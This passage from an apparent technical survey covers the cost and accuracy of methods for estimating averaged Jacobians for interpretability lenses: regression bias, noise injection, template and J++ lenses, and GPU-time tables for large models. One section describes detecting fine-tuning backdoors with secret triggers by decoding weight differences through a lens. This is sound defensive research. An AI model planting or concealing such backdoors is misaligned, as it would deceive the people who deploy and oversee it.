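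*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* applies the vector version to the Jacobian lens. If the activation $h$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The right side is the least-squares slope, generalized to vectors. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ separates the effects of correlated coordinates. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, and $f$ returns only the first, their covariances with $f$ are (1, 0.5). Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (1, 0), the correct derivatives.

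The regression takes one forward pass per prompt. For each source layer, it also accumulates two $d \times d$ matrices, the covariance of the activations and their covariance with the outputs, and inverts the activation covariance at the end. Updating both matrices takes about $4d^2$ operations per token, a sixth of what a standard layer uses in the forward pass.

The method needs a lot of text, however. The covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more than $d$ tokens, and the slope is very noisy unless there are many more. For $n$ independent Gaussian activations and a linear map that explains a share $R^2$ of the output's variance, the slope's relative error on typical activations is about

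$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n-d}}.$$

At a hidden size of 4,096, the default corpus of 128,000 tokens would give an error of 18% if $R^2$ were 0.5 and 55% if $R^2$ were 0.1. A low $R^2$ is likely, because the final states at later positions depend heavily on tokens that come after the activation. The error is also larger because tokens from the same text are not independent.

The regression estimate is noisiest in directions where activations vary little. A direction with 1% of the average variance has ten times the typical error. Probing with derivatives doesn't have this problem, because the size of the probe doesn't depend on the activations.

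### Activations that aren't Gaussian

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* also gives the exact bias for other distributions. The score $s(h)$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the activations' density. For any smooth density with suitable tails, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big].$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the score is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, which leads back to the regression formula. For any other distribution, the score has an additional part, $r(h)$. The least-squares slope $W$ then differs from the average Jacobian by

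$$W - \mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

The cubic shows how large this bias can be. For a symmetric variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative of $x^3$ is 3, but the regression slope is the mean of $x^4$. This is 1.8 for a uniform distribution and 6 for a double exponential, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. If $f$ is linear, the slope is correct for every distribution.

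In layer-by-layer measurements on Qwen3-8B, both this bias and the error from curvature shrank as the source layer approached the target, and the J-lens's overall error followed the predicted pattern. This suggests that regression is least reliable in early layers. It doesn't show that the activations are close to Gaussian, because the map is more nearly linear when fewer layers separate the source from the target, and the bias would then shrink for almost any distribution.

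The formula for the overall error also needs a correction, because it adds the squared prediction error of the best linear map to $\|W - \mathbb{E}[J]\|_F^2$, which has different units. The second term should be $\|(W - \mathbb{E}[J])\,\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2$, which gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more.

Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for 99% of tokens and ±10 for the others, and the later layers leave values between −1 and 1 unchanged but clip values outside that range to −1 or 1. The average derivative is 0.99, but the regression slope is 0.1 because only the rare outliers affect it.

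There seems to be no published reply to this objection. The exact formula already allows for non-Gaussian activations, so the objection is about how large the bias is. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same identity for a different lens, also acknowledge that activations aren't Gaussian.

One could drop the Gaussian assumption by estimating the score itself. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations. It mixes an activation $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and trains a network $\hat u$ to predict $\epsilon - z_0$. The score of $z_t$ is then approximately $-(z_t + (1-t)\hat u)/t$, which approaches the score of the activations as $t$ gets small. But dividing by a small $t$ magnifies any error in $\hat u$. There seems to be no test of this approach for estimating Jacobians.

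### Correlation instead of effect

Even perfectly Gaussian activations would leave a second problem. A final state depends on activations at many positions, which are correlated with one another, so a regression on one position also picks up the effects of the others. Let $J_s$ be the average Jacobian from position $s$ to some output. If the activations at all positions are jointly Gaussian, regressing that output on $h_t$ alone gives

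$$J_t + \sum_{s \ne t} J_s\,\text{Cov}(h_s, h_t)\,\text{Cov}(h_t)^{-1}.$$

In the earlier example with two positions, the second output is $3h_1 + 5h_2$. If the two activations have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, regressing the output on $h_1$ alone gives a slope of $3 + 5 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, but the derivative with respect to $h_1$ is only 3. Including all positions in the regression would remove this error, but with 128 tokens the regression would have 128 times as many inputs.

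In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured the gap between regression slopes and gradients in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. They regressed the log-probability of the correct answer on the score of one sparse autoencoder feature at the last position, then compared the slope with the average gradient along that feature's direction. The median gradient was 3% to 5% as large as the slope. When they steered the models by small amounts, the results closely matched the gradients.

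Guo and colleagues also removed single features. When a removal had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases and regressions in 17% to 35%, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Guo and colleagues prove that, for steering, the gap is the sum of two terms, one from curvature and non-Gaussian activations and one from omitted variables. Each term was typically at least about half as large as the slope. A lens regression should do better than these regressions, which each had one input and at most 11 prompts, but it would still omit the other positions.

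Regression on natural activations also can't measure the effect of directions in which the activations never vary, because adding any linear function of such a direction to the network leaves its outputs on the data unchanged. Under the conditions of Mackey and colleagues' result about the activation manifold, the averaged Jacobian could even change by any matrix without affecting the regression.

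The tuned lens is an example of how learning from natural activations can affect readouts. It is trained to match output distributions rather than by least squares, but like regression it learns only from correlations in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found that on the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence, while the J-lens showed a series of intermediate concepts. Concepts such as "Mars" sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's readouts, but output predictions pushed them out of the top ranks.

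Part of the tuned lens's behavior comes from its constant vector. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix was close to the identity and the constant accounted for nearly all the difference from the logit lens, so the tuned lens's output depended little on the activation. A regression lens could leave out the constant, but its matrix would still contain the correlations.

### The template lens

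Gurnee and colleagues use Stein's identity to build lens vectors for words that span several tokens, which the J-lens can't represent. Let $g(h)$ be the probability that the model continues with a word $w$. For a Gaussian activation, the average gradient of $g$ is $\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(h)(h-\mu)]$. If $g$ is close to 1 on passages that lead up to $w$ and close to 0 on others, the expectation is proportional to $\mu_w - \mu$, where $\mu_w$ is the mean activation at the end of the passages that lead up to $w$. This gives the template

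$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where a small $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable.

The activations come from passages, varied in topic and style, that Claude wrote for about 12,700 common words. Each passage ended where its word would naturally come next and never contained that word. To read an activation, one takes its dot product with each template.

On the blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed only the fragment "black", while the template lens showed "blackmail". In another test, the model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first tokens did not.

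On 126 multi-step prompts, the J-lens's success rate fell sharply as the intermediate word got longer, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant. The two lenses were about equally good for single-token words. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and better at swaps on this set, but the reverse was true on the original set of 50 prompts.

The template lens also has some of the expected weaknesses of a regression. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues had to filter out a few irrelevant words that kept appearing near the top of its rankings. Even at the last layer, the model's next word was among the top ten only 67% of the time.

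Each template takes a few hundred forward passes, so the full list would take 3.8 million at 300 passages per word. A default J-lens takes 6.1 million backward passes at a hidden size of 6,144, but one fitted on 100 prompts would take only about 610,000. The template lens is therefore worth using for its longer words rather than to save computation.

Gong and colleagues tested the template lens on five open models, using 2,400 prompts with an unstated multi-token concept. On average, it put the right concept in the top ten for 21.7% of prompts. Their Concept Lens reached 36.6% with clues from the J-lens and 54.5% with clues from the R-lens. They used their own normalized scoring rule for the templates, which may have affected the comparison. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a ready-made template lens for Qwen3.6-27B, with 13,174 words and phrases at all 64 layers.

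### Adding noise to the activations

For a given prompt, an activation has only one value, so ordinary text never shows what would happen if it alone were different. One can create that variation by adding Gaussian noise and regressing the change in the output on the noise. Let $F$ be the rest of the network, $z_i$ a standard Gaussian vector and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. The simplest estimate from $K$ noise vectors is

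$$\hat J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{F(h + \sigma z_i) - F(h)}{\sigma}\,z_i^\top, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat J] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[J(h + \sigma z)\big].$$

The second equation is Stein's identity applied to $z$, which really is Gaussian. Because $z$ is also independent of the rest of the prompt, correlations between positions no longer bias the estimate. Subtracting $F(h)$ leaves the estimate's mean unchanged but greatly reduces its variance. Adding the same $z$ at every position and summing the outputs covers all positions, as with tangents in forward mode.

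For small $\sigma$, each term is close to the random probe $(Jz)z^\top$ described earlier, so the relative error for one prompt is again $\sqrt{(d+1)/K}$.

Proper least squares is much more accurate. If $y_i$ is the change in the output divided by $\sigma$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat J = \Big(\sum_i y_i z_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

For a linear network, $d$ samples from one prompt now give the exact matrix. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) similarly finds that linear interpolation, which solves for the gradient, is generally more accurate than averaging over random directions.

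One can also pool samples from many prompts, with a new noise vector for each. If differences between prompts are spread evenly over directions, the squared error for $B$ samples is about $d\,s^2/(B-d)$, where $s^2$ is again the prompt-to-prompt variance. With 32,000 samples, a hidden size of 3,584 and Olmo's prompt noise, the error would be about 20%. This is close to the 19% calculated earlier for an exact fit and well below the 39% for simple averaging. The same correction works for random VJPs if there are well over $d$ of them.

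Adding noise doesn't reduce the arithmetic, though. Each sample takes a noisy pass and a baseline pass from the source layer onward. Replacing the baseline pass with one with noise $-z$ takes the same computation and cancels the leading error from curvature. Each source layer also needs its own samples, as in forward mode. As with finite differences, the main advantage is that the method needs only inference software.

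The bias depends on the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. For $x^3$ at $x = 1$, the true derivative is 3 but the smoothed derivative is $3 + 3\sigma^2$, which is 3.03 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 6 at $\sigma = 1$. In $d$ dimensions, the noise vector's length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so even $\sigma = 0.01$ moves a 6,144-dimensional activation by about 0.78.

If $\sigma$ is too small, rounding errors dominate, as with finite differences. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) derives a noise size of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_f/L}$, where $\varepsilon_f$ bounds the error in each function value and $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. With $\varepsilon_f = 0.0001$ and $L = 1$, the noise size is 0.01.

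For a single transformer layer, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the Jacobian predicts the response to small perturbations with a consistent error of about 5%. An error from curvature alone would shrink with the perturbation, so rounding may cause some of the 5%. The error could be larger over dozens of layers, so a fit is worth repeating with half the noise to see whether the result changes.

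*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) uses regression on noise to train small networks whose units fire only when noise is present. Regressing each layer's inputs on the previous layer's fluctuating outputs recovers the weights between them, which then carry the error signal backward. In networks with up to four hidden layers, accuracy on a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits stayed within two percentage points of ordinary backpropagation. This layer-by-layer approach would be much harder to use for a transformer's Jacobian, because attention connects all the positions.

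Regression on natural activations could still save computation as a control variate for random probing, with the probes correcting its bias. If the regression slope differed from the averaged Jacobian by half that Jacobian's norm, simple random probing with Olmo's prompt noise would need about 1.8 times as many products as an exact fit, compared with about four times without the regression. Fitting the regression would add only one forward pass per prompt.

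## Cost and accuracy of each method at hidden sizes of 6,000 and above

On a large model, even a single product takes a noticeable amount of GPU time. In *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, eight H200 GPUs took 526 seconds to compute 6,144 VJPs on a 128-token prompt. One product therefore took

$$\frac{8 \times 526}{6{,}144} \approx 0.69 \text{ GPU-seconds}.$$

Multiplying this figure by the number of products a method uses gives its approximate GPU time on a model like Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters and a hidden size of 6,144.

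### Assumptions behind the figure

The figure assumes large batches. Each backward pass in the Inkling fit carried 64 vectors and took about 5.5 seconds. A pass with 32 vectors might take almost as long, because the GPUs must still load and expand the same weights. A method that uses 32 probes per prompt should therefore process two prompts together, or its GPU time could nearly double.

It also assumes similar hardware and software, and this assumption matters more. Fireworks AI's fit of Kimi K3 took about 31 times as long per product as the Inkling fit, although Kimi K3 has only 2.5 times as many active parameters. The Inkling fit reached only about 1.5% of the GPUs' peak speed. Better code could reduce the time for every derivative-based method by a similar factor, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute times.

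The last assumption is that a JVP takes as long as a VJP. This is about right for the arithmetic of true forward mode, but the double-backward method takes several passes per JVP. With that method, low-rank approximation could take considerably longer than the table shows.

### The methods on one scale

The error percentages below are relative to the Frobenius norm of the averaged Jacobian, except for regression, where the error is on typical activations. They assume the prompt noise measured on Olmo 3, where one prompt's Jacobian differs from the average by about 57%. Only the time for the 250-prompt exact fit comes from a measurement on Inkling, and all the other figures are calculated.

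| Method | Prompts | Products | GPU-hours | Kind of error | Do more prompts cure it? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 250 | 1.5 million | 292 | Noise, 4% | Yes | Measured |
| Exact | 10 | 61,440 | 12 | Noise, 18% | Yes | Calculated |
| 32 new random probes per prompt | 1,000 | 32,000 | 6 | Noise, 50% | Yes | Calculated |
| 32 complementary probes per prompt | 1,000 | 32,000 | 6 | Noise, 25% | Yes | Calculated |
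| 1,000 chosen tokens | 100 | 100,000 | 19 | Omission of other tokens | No | Calculated |
| Rank 256, earliest layer only | 250 | 133,000 | 25 | Truncation | No | Calculated |
| Rank 256, all 65 layers | 250 | Equivalent of 2.3 million | 430 | Truncation | No | Calculated |
| Regression | 43,000 | None (43,000 forward passes) | 9 | Bias, plus 10% noise | Only the noise | Calculated |

The third row uses the same recipe as the *jspace lenses* fitted with random probes. The calculated error rises from 41% for their Llama model to 50% here, because the same number of products must cover more directions.

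The rank-256 rows use ten extra random vectors as a safety margin, so fitting one layer takes 266 VJPs and 266 JVPs per prompt. Later layers take less time. Fitting all 65 layers takes about 47% more computation than the exact fit the method is meant to replace, because each layer needs its own JVPs. The truncation error for Inkling is unknown. For the two invented spectra used earlier, it would be practically zero with fast decay and at least 58% with slow decay.

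The regression row assumes that tokens are independent and that the linear map explains a tenth of the output's variance. If the map explained half, about 4,800 prompts and one GPU-hour would give the same noise. Regression also needs only inference software, which developers have optimized far more than backward passes through 4-bit weights, so it could be much faster than the table's estimate, though its bias would be the same in either case.

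The release does include a check on sampling noise, but it is hard to convert into an error. The two halves of the corpus gave lenses with a median centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.997. As Elie explains, CKA makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of J-lens vectors for each lens, then takes the cosine between the two tables. Noise in individual vectors partly cancels in these dot products. If the noise spreads evenly over all $d$ input directions and the J-lens vectors have effective rank $r$, then for small errors

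$$1 - \text{CKA} \approx \frac{2e^2r}{d},$$

where $e$ is the relative error of each half. Elie found effective ranks of 200 to 600 in the middle layers of other models. At 400, a CKA of 0.997 would mean an error of about 15% in each half. If the noise were instead confined to the same directions as the signal, the error would be about 4%. Olmo's noise predicts 5%, so the check is compatible with the table but doesn't confirm it. Comparing the two published halves entry by entry would give a better estimate without running the model.

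### One lens for a new model

The fastest way to get a lens is to download one, for example from the *jacobian-lens* collection. If none exists for the model, an exact fit on ten prompts takes about 12 GPU-hours on a model like Inkling, or $47 at $4 per GPU-hour. This takes less GPU time than computing 1,000 chosen tokens on 100 prompts, and it covers the whole vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ten prompts were enough to beat the older lenses.

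One can add more prompts later and merge the results. Going from 10 to 25 prompts takes another 18 GPU-hours and reduces the calculated error from 18% to 11.5%. Going from 25 to 100 takes another 88 GPU-hours and reduces it to 5.7%.

Complementary probes are the main alternative for the same 12 GPU-hours. This method would compute 64 directions on each of 960 prompts, instead of all 6,144 directions on ten prompts, so that the prompts together cover every direction ten times. The calculated Frobenius error is again 18%, and the additional forward passes add less than 2% to the time. The larger set of prompts can cover a wider range of subjects. But there seems to be no published test of this method on a language model, and a mistake in assigning directions would be easy to miss. Comparing it with an exact lens on a small model would be a sensible first step.

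Using a list takes much less time when the goal is only to track a fixed set of concepts. On Inkling, the 50 anchor words in the earlier *U-Space* example would take about 20 GPU-minutes for 100 prompts, because the method needs only one layer, two thirds of the way up. Each anchor needs its own product because the method scales each anchor's vector to unit length before averaging the vectors within each category.

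### Many checkpoints, or many kinds of context

Fitting 100 checkpoints exactly would take about 1,200 GPU-hours with ten prompts each, or 29,000 with 250. Measuring only how much the Jacobian changes during training, using 32 shared probes on 25 prompts, takes 800 products per checkpoint. This takes about 9 GPU-minutes per checkpoint, or 15 GPU-hours for all 100, but the result can't be used to produce readouts.

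To get a full lens for every checkpoint, one can fit a single reference checkpoint exactly and use it as the control variate for all the others, with the same probes and prompts throughout. The probe products for the reference checkpoint need computing only once. After averaging, they form one estimated matrix per layer, which one can store and subtract from every later estimate:

$$\hat J_{\text{new}} = J_{\text{ref}} + \big(\hat J^{\text{probe}}_{\text{new}} - \hat J^{\text{probe}}_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

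If the change on a typical prompt is again 20% of the average's norm, fitting each new lens with 32,000 products would take 6 GPU-hours and add at most 9% error. An exact fit on ten prompts would take twice as long and add 18%. Over a long training run, the change would eventually exceed 20%, which would require new reference fits.

One lens is enough for some comparisons between versions of a model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that fine-tuning has planted and that a secret trigger switches on. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, find the leading singular directions of the difference, and decode these into tokens with the original model's lens. Checking a hundred fine-tuned versions of Inkling this way would require fitting only one lens.

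They also tested the J++ lens, which shows how to make separate Jacobians for different kinds of context without multiplying the computation. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Sort the activations at each layer into eight clusters.
2. Average the Jacobian separately over the token positions in each cluster.
3. Choose a weight for each cluster, which may be negative, so that the combined lens recovers known intermediate concepts. For example, a prompt might ask how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, and the lens should show "heart".
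4. Add up the eight matrices with these weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

One fit for all eight clusters on 64 prompts, the number used for Qwen3.5-4B, takes about 75 GPU-hours on Inkling. Eight separate fits would take about 600, but the clusters group source positions, so each backward pass can serve all eight. The running totals take up eight times as much memory as they would for a single fit, or 78 gigabytes in 32-bit precision for 65 layers.

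The J++ lens also uses the modified backward pass of the R-lens. *R-lens* describes the modification as adding several stop-gradients, points where differentiation stops. This should add little or no time, but the fit can't reuse the rows of an ordinary J-lens.

Splitting the data makes each cluster's matrix noisier. If each 128-token prompt contributes 111 source positions, 64 prompts contain 7,104, or an average of 888 per cluster. A cluster with only 1% of the positions would have 71. If the eight clusters are equally large and equally noisy, with independent errors, weighting them equally gives the same error as an ordinary fit, while averaging two and discarding the other six doubles the error, from 7% to 14% with Olmo's noise. Discarding clusters therefore helps only if they are unusually noisy or misleading, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey report some are.

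The backdoor tests suggest that the J++ lens can be better than the J-lens even with a smaller corpus. Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted their J-lens on 300 passages, almost five times as many as the J++ lens used. Yet when used to decode the weight differences, the J++ lens ranked a word describing the hidden behavior higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings. It also placed such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12. The J-lens tended to raise the same unrelated tokens at many layers. All the tests used one 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run per backdoor. Because the J++ lens also uses labeled tasks and a different backward pass, the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the clusters.

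Random probes would be risky here because the weights in step 3 depend on how good each cluster's readouts are, and probe noise could make a useful cluster look bad. Complementary probes can also leave parts of a cluster's matrix empty. If the prompts assigned to rows 1 to 64 contain no positions from that cluster, those rows are never filled.

The saving also doesn't apply to fitting separate lenses for different kinds of text, such as code, fiction and legal documents, because each lens needs its own prompts. Elie cautions that the averaged Jacobian depends on the text used to fit it. Fitting lenses for eight kinds of text, with ten prompts each, would take 94 GPU-hours.

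### The Jacobian of a single prompt

Explaining one surprising answer may require the Jacobian for the prompt that produced it, rather than an average over prompts. Computing that matrix exactly for all 65 source layers takes 6,144 products, or 70 GPU-minutes, which is about nine minutes on eight GPUs.

For a single prompt, random probing is a poor substitute for the exact calculation because there are no other prompts over which its errors could cancel. With 32 perpendicular probes, the error is about 14 times the norm of the matrix. It is still 100% of the norm with half the products of an exact calculation, and 33% with 90% of them. Complementary probes don't help either, since using a complete set on one prompt is the same as doing the exact calculation.

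For narrower questions, the other methods save a lot of time:

| What one wants to know about the prompt | Products | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| The linear readout of one activation | 1 JVP | 0.7 seconds |
| The directions that raise 50 chosen tokens | 50 VJPs | 34 seconds |
| The squared Frobenius norm to within 5%, if the effective rank is 10 | 80 VJPs | 55 seconds |
| The 256 strongest directions at one layer | 532 | 6 minutes |
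| The whole matrix at every layer | 6,144 VJPs | 70 minutes |

The times in the upper rows again assume full batches. A product computed alone could take as long as a batch of 64, or about 44 GPU-seconds.

Low-rank approximation is more promising for a single prompt's Jacobian than for an average over prompts, because averaging tends to flatten the singular values. But it makes sense only for a few layers, since a rank-256 approximation of every layer would again take longer than the exact calculation.

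Explaining the next token normally means placing the cotangent only at the last position instead of at every position. This takes the same number of products, and each backward pass gives one row of a separate Jacobian for every earlier token. Storing all of these matrices for 128 tokens and 65 layers would take about 630 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so it helps to choose which layers and positions to save before starting.

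### Hidden size and active parameters

Many of the largest open models have a hidden size only slightly above Inkling's. *DeepSeek V4*, a comparison of three generations of DeepSeek's models, lists 7,168 for V3, V3.2 and V4-Pro. Kimi K3's model card lists the same size. Lockwood, in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, explains that the 16,384 in V4-Pro's specifications is the width of an intermediate step within attention, whose result the model projects back to 7,168. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, does have a hidden size of 16,384. It is a dense model, so every token uses all 405 billion parameters.

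The time per product grows with the number of active parameters, and an exact fit needs $d$ products per prompt. The table scales the Inkling measurement accordingly.

| Model | Hidden size | Active parameters | GPU-seconds per product | GPU-hours, exact fit on ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 6,144 | 41 billion | 0.69 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 37 billion | 0.62 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 49 billion | 0.82 | 16 |
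| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 104 billion | 1.7 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 405 billion | 6.8 | 308 |

From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, the hidden size stayed the same and the number of active parameters rose by about a third. Every derivative-based method therefore takes about a third longer, which gives no reason to prefer sketching. The exact fit takes 26 times as long for Llama 3.1 405B as for Inkling, with active parameters contributing a factor of 9.9 and hidden size a factor of 2.7. Only the increase in hidden size adds to the advantage of methods that use a fixed number of products.

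Using a list of 1,000 tokens, for example, saves 84% of the products at a hidden size of 6,144 and 94% at 16,384. With 32,000 products and new random probes, the error of the whole matrix rises from 50% to 83% between these sizes, but the noise in one token's cosine with the response stays at about 0.006. Random probes therefore become more attractive for readouts as the hidden size grows.

Estimating the Jacobian of a better model doesn't always take more computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs about as well as V4-Pro with 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. If time scales with active parameters, a Jacobian product on this model would take between a sixth and a third as long as on V4-Pro.

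Changes in architecture can also make hidden size a less complete measure of cost. DeepSeek's V4 models replace the ordinary residual stream with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams and mix them between layers. Someone fitting a lens has to decide whether to combine the streams or treat them separately. Separate source streams would add columns to the Jacobian without adding VJPs, but separate target streams would require more VJPs. The published lens for V4-Flash uses a single width of 4,096.

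### Storage, memory and long texts

At two bytes per entry, the full lens for Inkling takes 4.9 gigabytes, and one for Llama 3.1 405B with 125 source layers would take 67 gigabytes. At a hidden size of 6,144, a rank-256 approximation stores about a twelfth as many numbers as the full matrix, and a list of 1,000 tokens stores about a sixth. Saving disk space doesn't require sketching during the fit, because an exact lens can be compressed afterward. New random probes save no storage, because averaging their estimates produces a full matrix.

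Jacobians for recurrent models can require much more storage. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fit Jacobian lenses to Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a recurrent state. On Mamba-2, the lens for this state recovered intermediate concepts better than the lens for the residual stream in all six groups of tasks. Reverse mode still needs only one VJP per output coordinate, or 2,560 per prompt. But with the standard Mamba-2 settings, each layer's state has 655,360 numbers, so its Jacobian has 256 times as many entries as the residual stream's and takes 3.4 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per entry. Storing rows only for a chosen list of tokens would help considerably, since each token needs only one row per layer.

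Sketching does not reduce the activation memory for a single VJP. The backward pass needs the same stored values, about 1 gigabyte for a 128-token prompt on Inkling, whether the fit uses 32 products per prompt or 6,144. Backpropagating fewer vectors at once saves some memory, but an exact fit can do that too. Checkpointing and forward mode do reduce activation memory.

The model's weights are a larger obstacle. In 16-bit precision, Inkling's 975 billion parameters would fill almost 2 terabytes, too much for a machine with eight 141-gigabyte H200s. The 4-bit version needs roughly 550 gigabytes, including a scale factor for every 16 weights, so it fits. Rounding the weights causes no difficulty in the backward pass, because they are constants in derivatives with respect to activations. The resulting lens describes the 4-bit model, which may differ slightly from the original. Rounding the activations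 as well would be harder to handle, because the derivative of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the software would have to ignore that step while differentiating.

Sketching doesn't reduce the memory needed for weights, and it can make expanding them less efficient. An exact fit expands each weight once for 64 vectors. A fit with only a few probes per prompt expands each weight for fewer vectors, unless it processes several prompts together.

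A product takes at least 32 times as long at 4,096 tokens as at 128, so computing the exact Jacobian for one 4,096-token prompt on Inkling would take about 37 GPU-hours. The longer prompt would also provide about 37 times as many usable source positions, so the time per position hardly changes. However, those positions all come from one text, so they represent the variety of contexts less well than the same number from many texts.

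Short prompts can still give wrong estimates of long-range effects. In one of Elie's Qwen models, a nudge in the middle layers had 0.56 times as much effect after 96 tokens as after 12 when the texts were 128 tokens long, but only 0.26 times as much when they were 4,096 tokens long. Using more short prompts would not correct this with any Jacobian method.

At Kimi K3's million-token limit, the earlier estimate of ten stored vectors per token per layer would give about 14 terabytes of activations. Sketching reduces the number of passes through such a text, but each product still has to process all of it. Newer forms of attention may help more. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the later K3.1 Pro replaces full attention with sparse attention in 24 of its 93 layers, so that each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. This makes each product faster on long texts, but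 the derivative treats the choice of attended tokens as fixed, so it misses any effect that a larger change would have by altering that choice.
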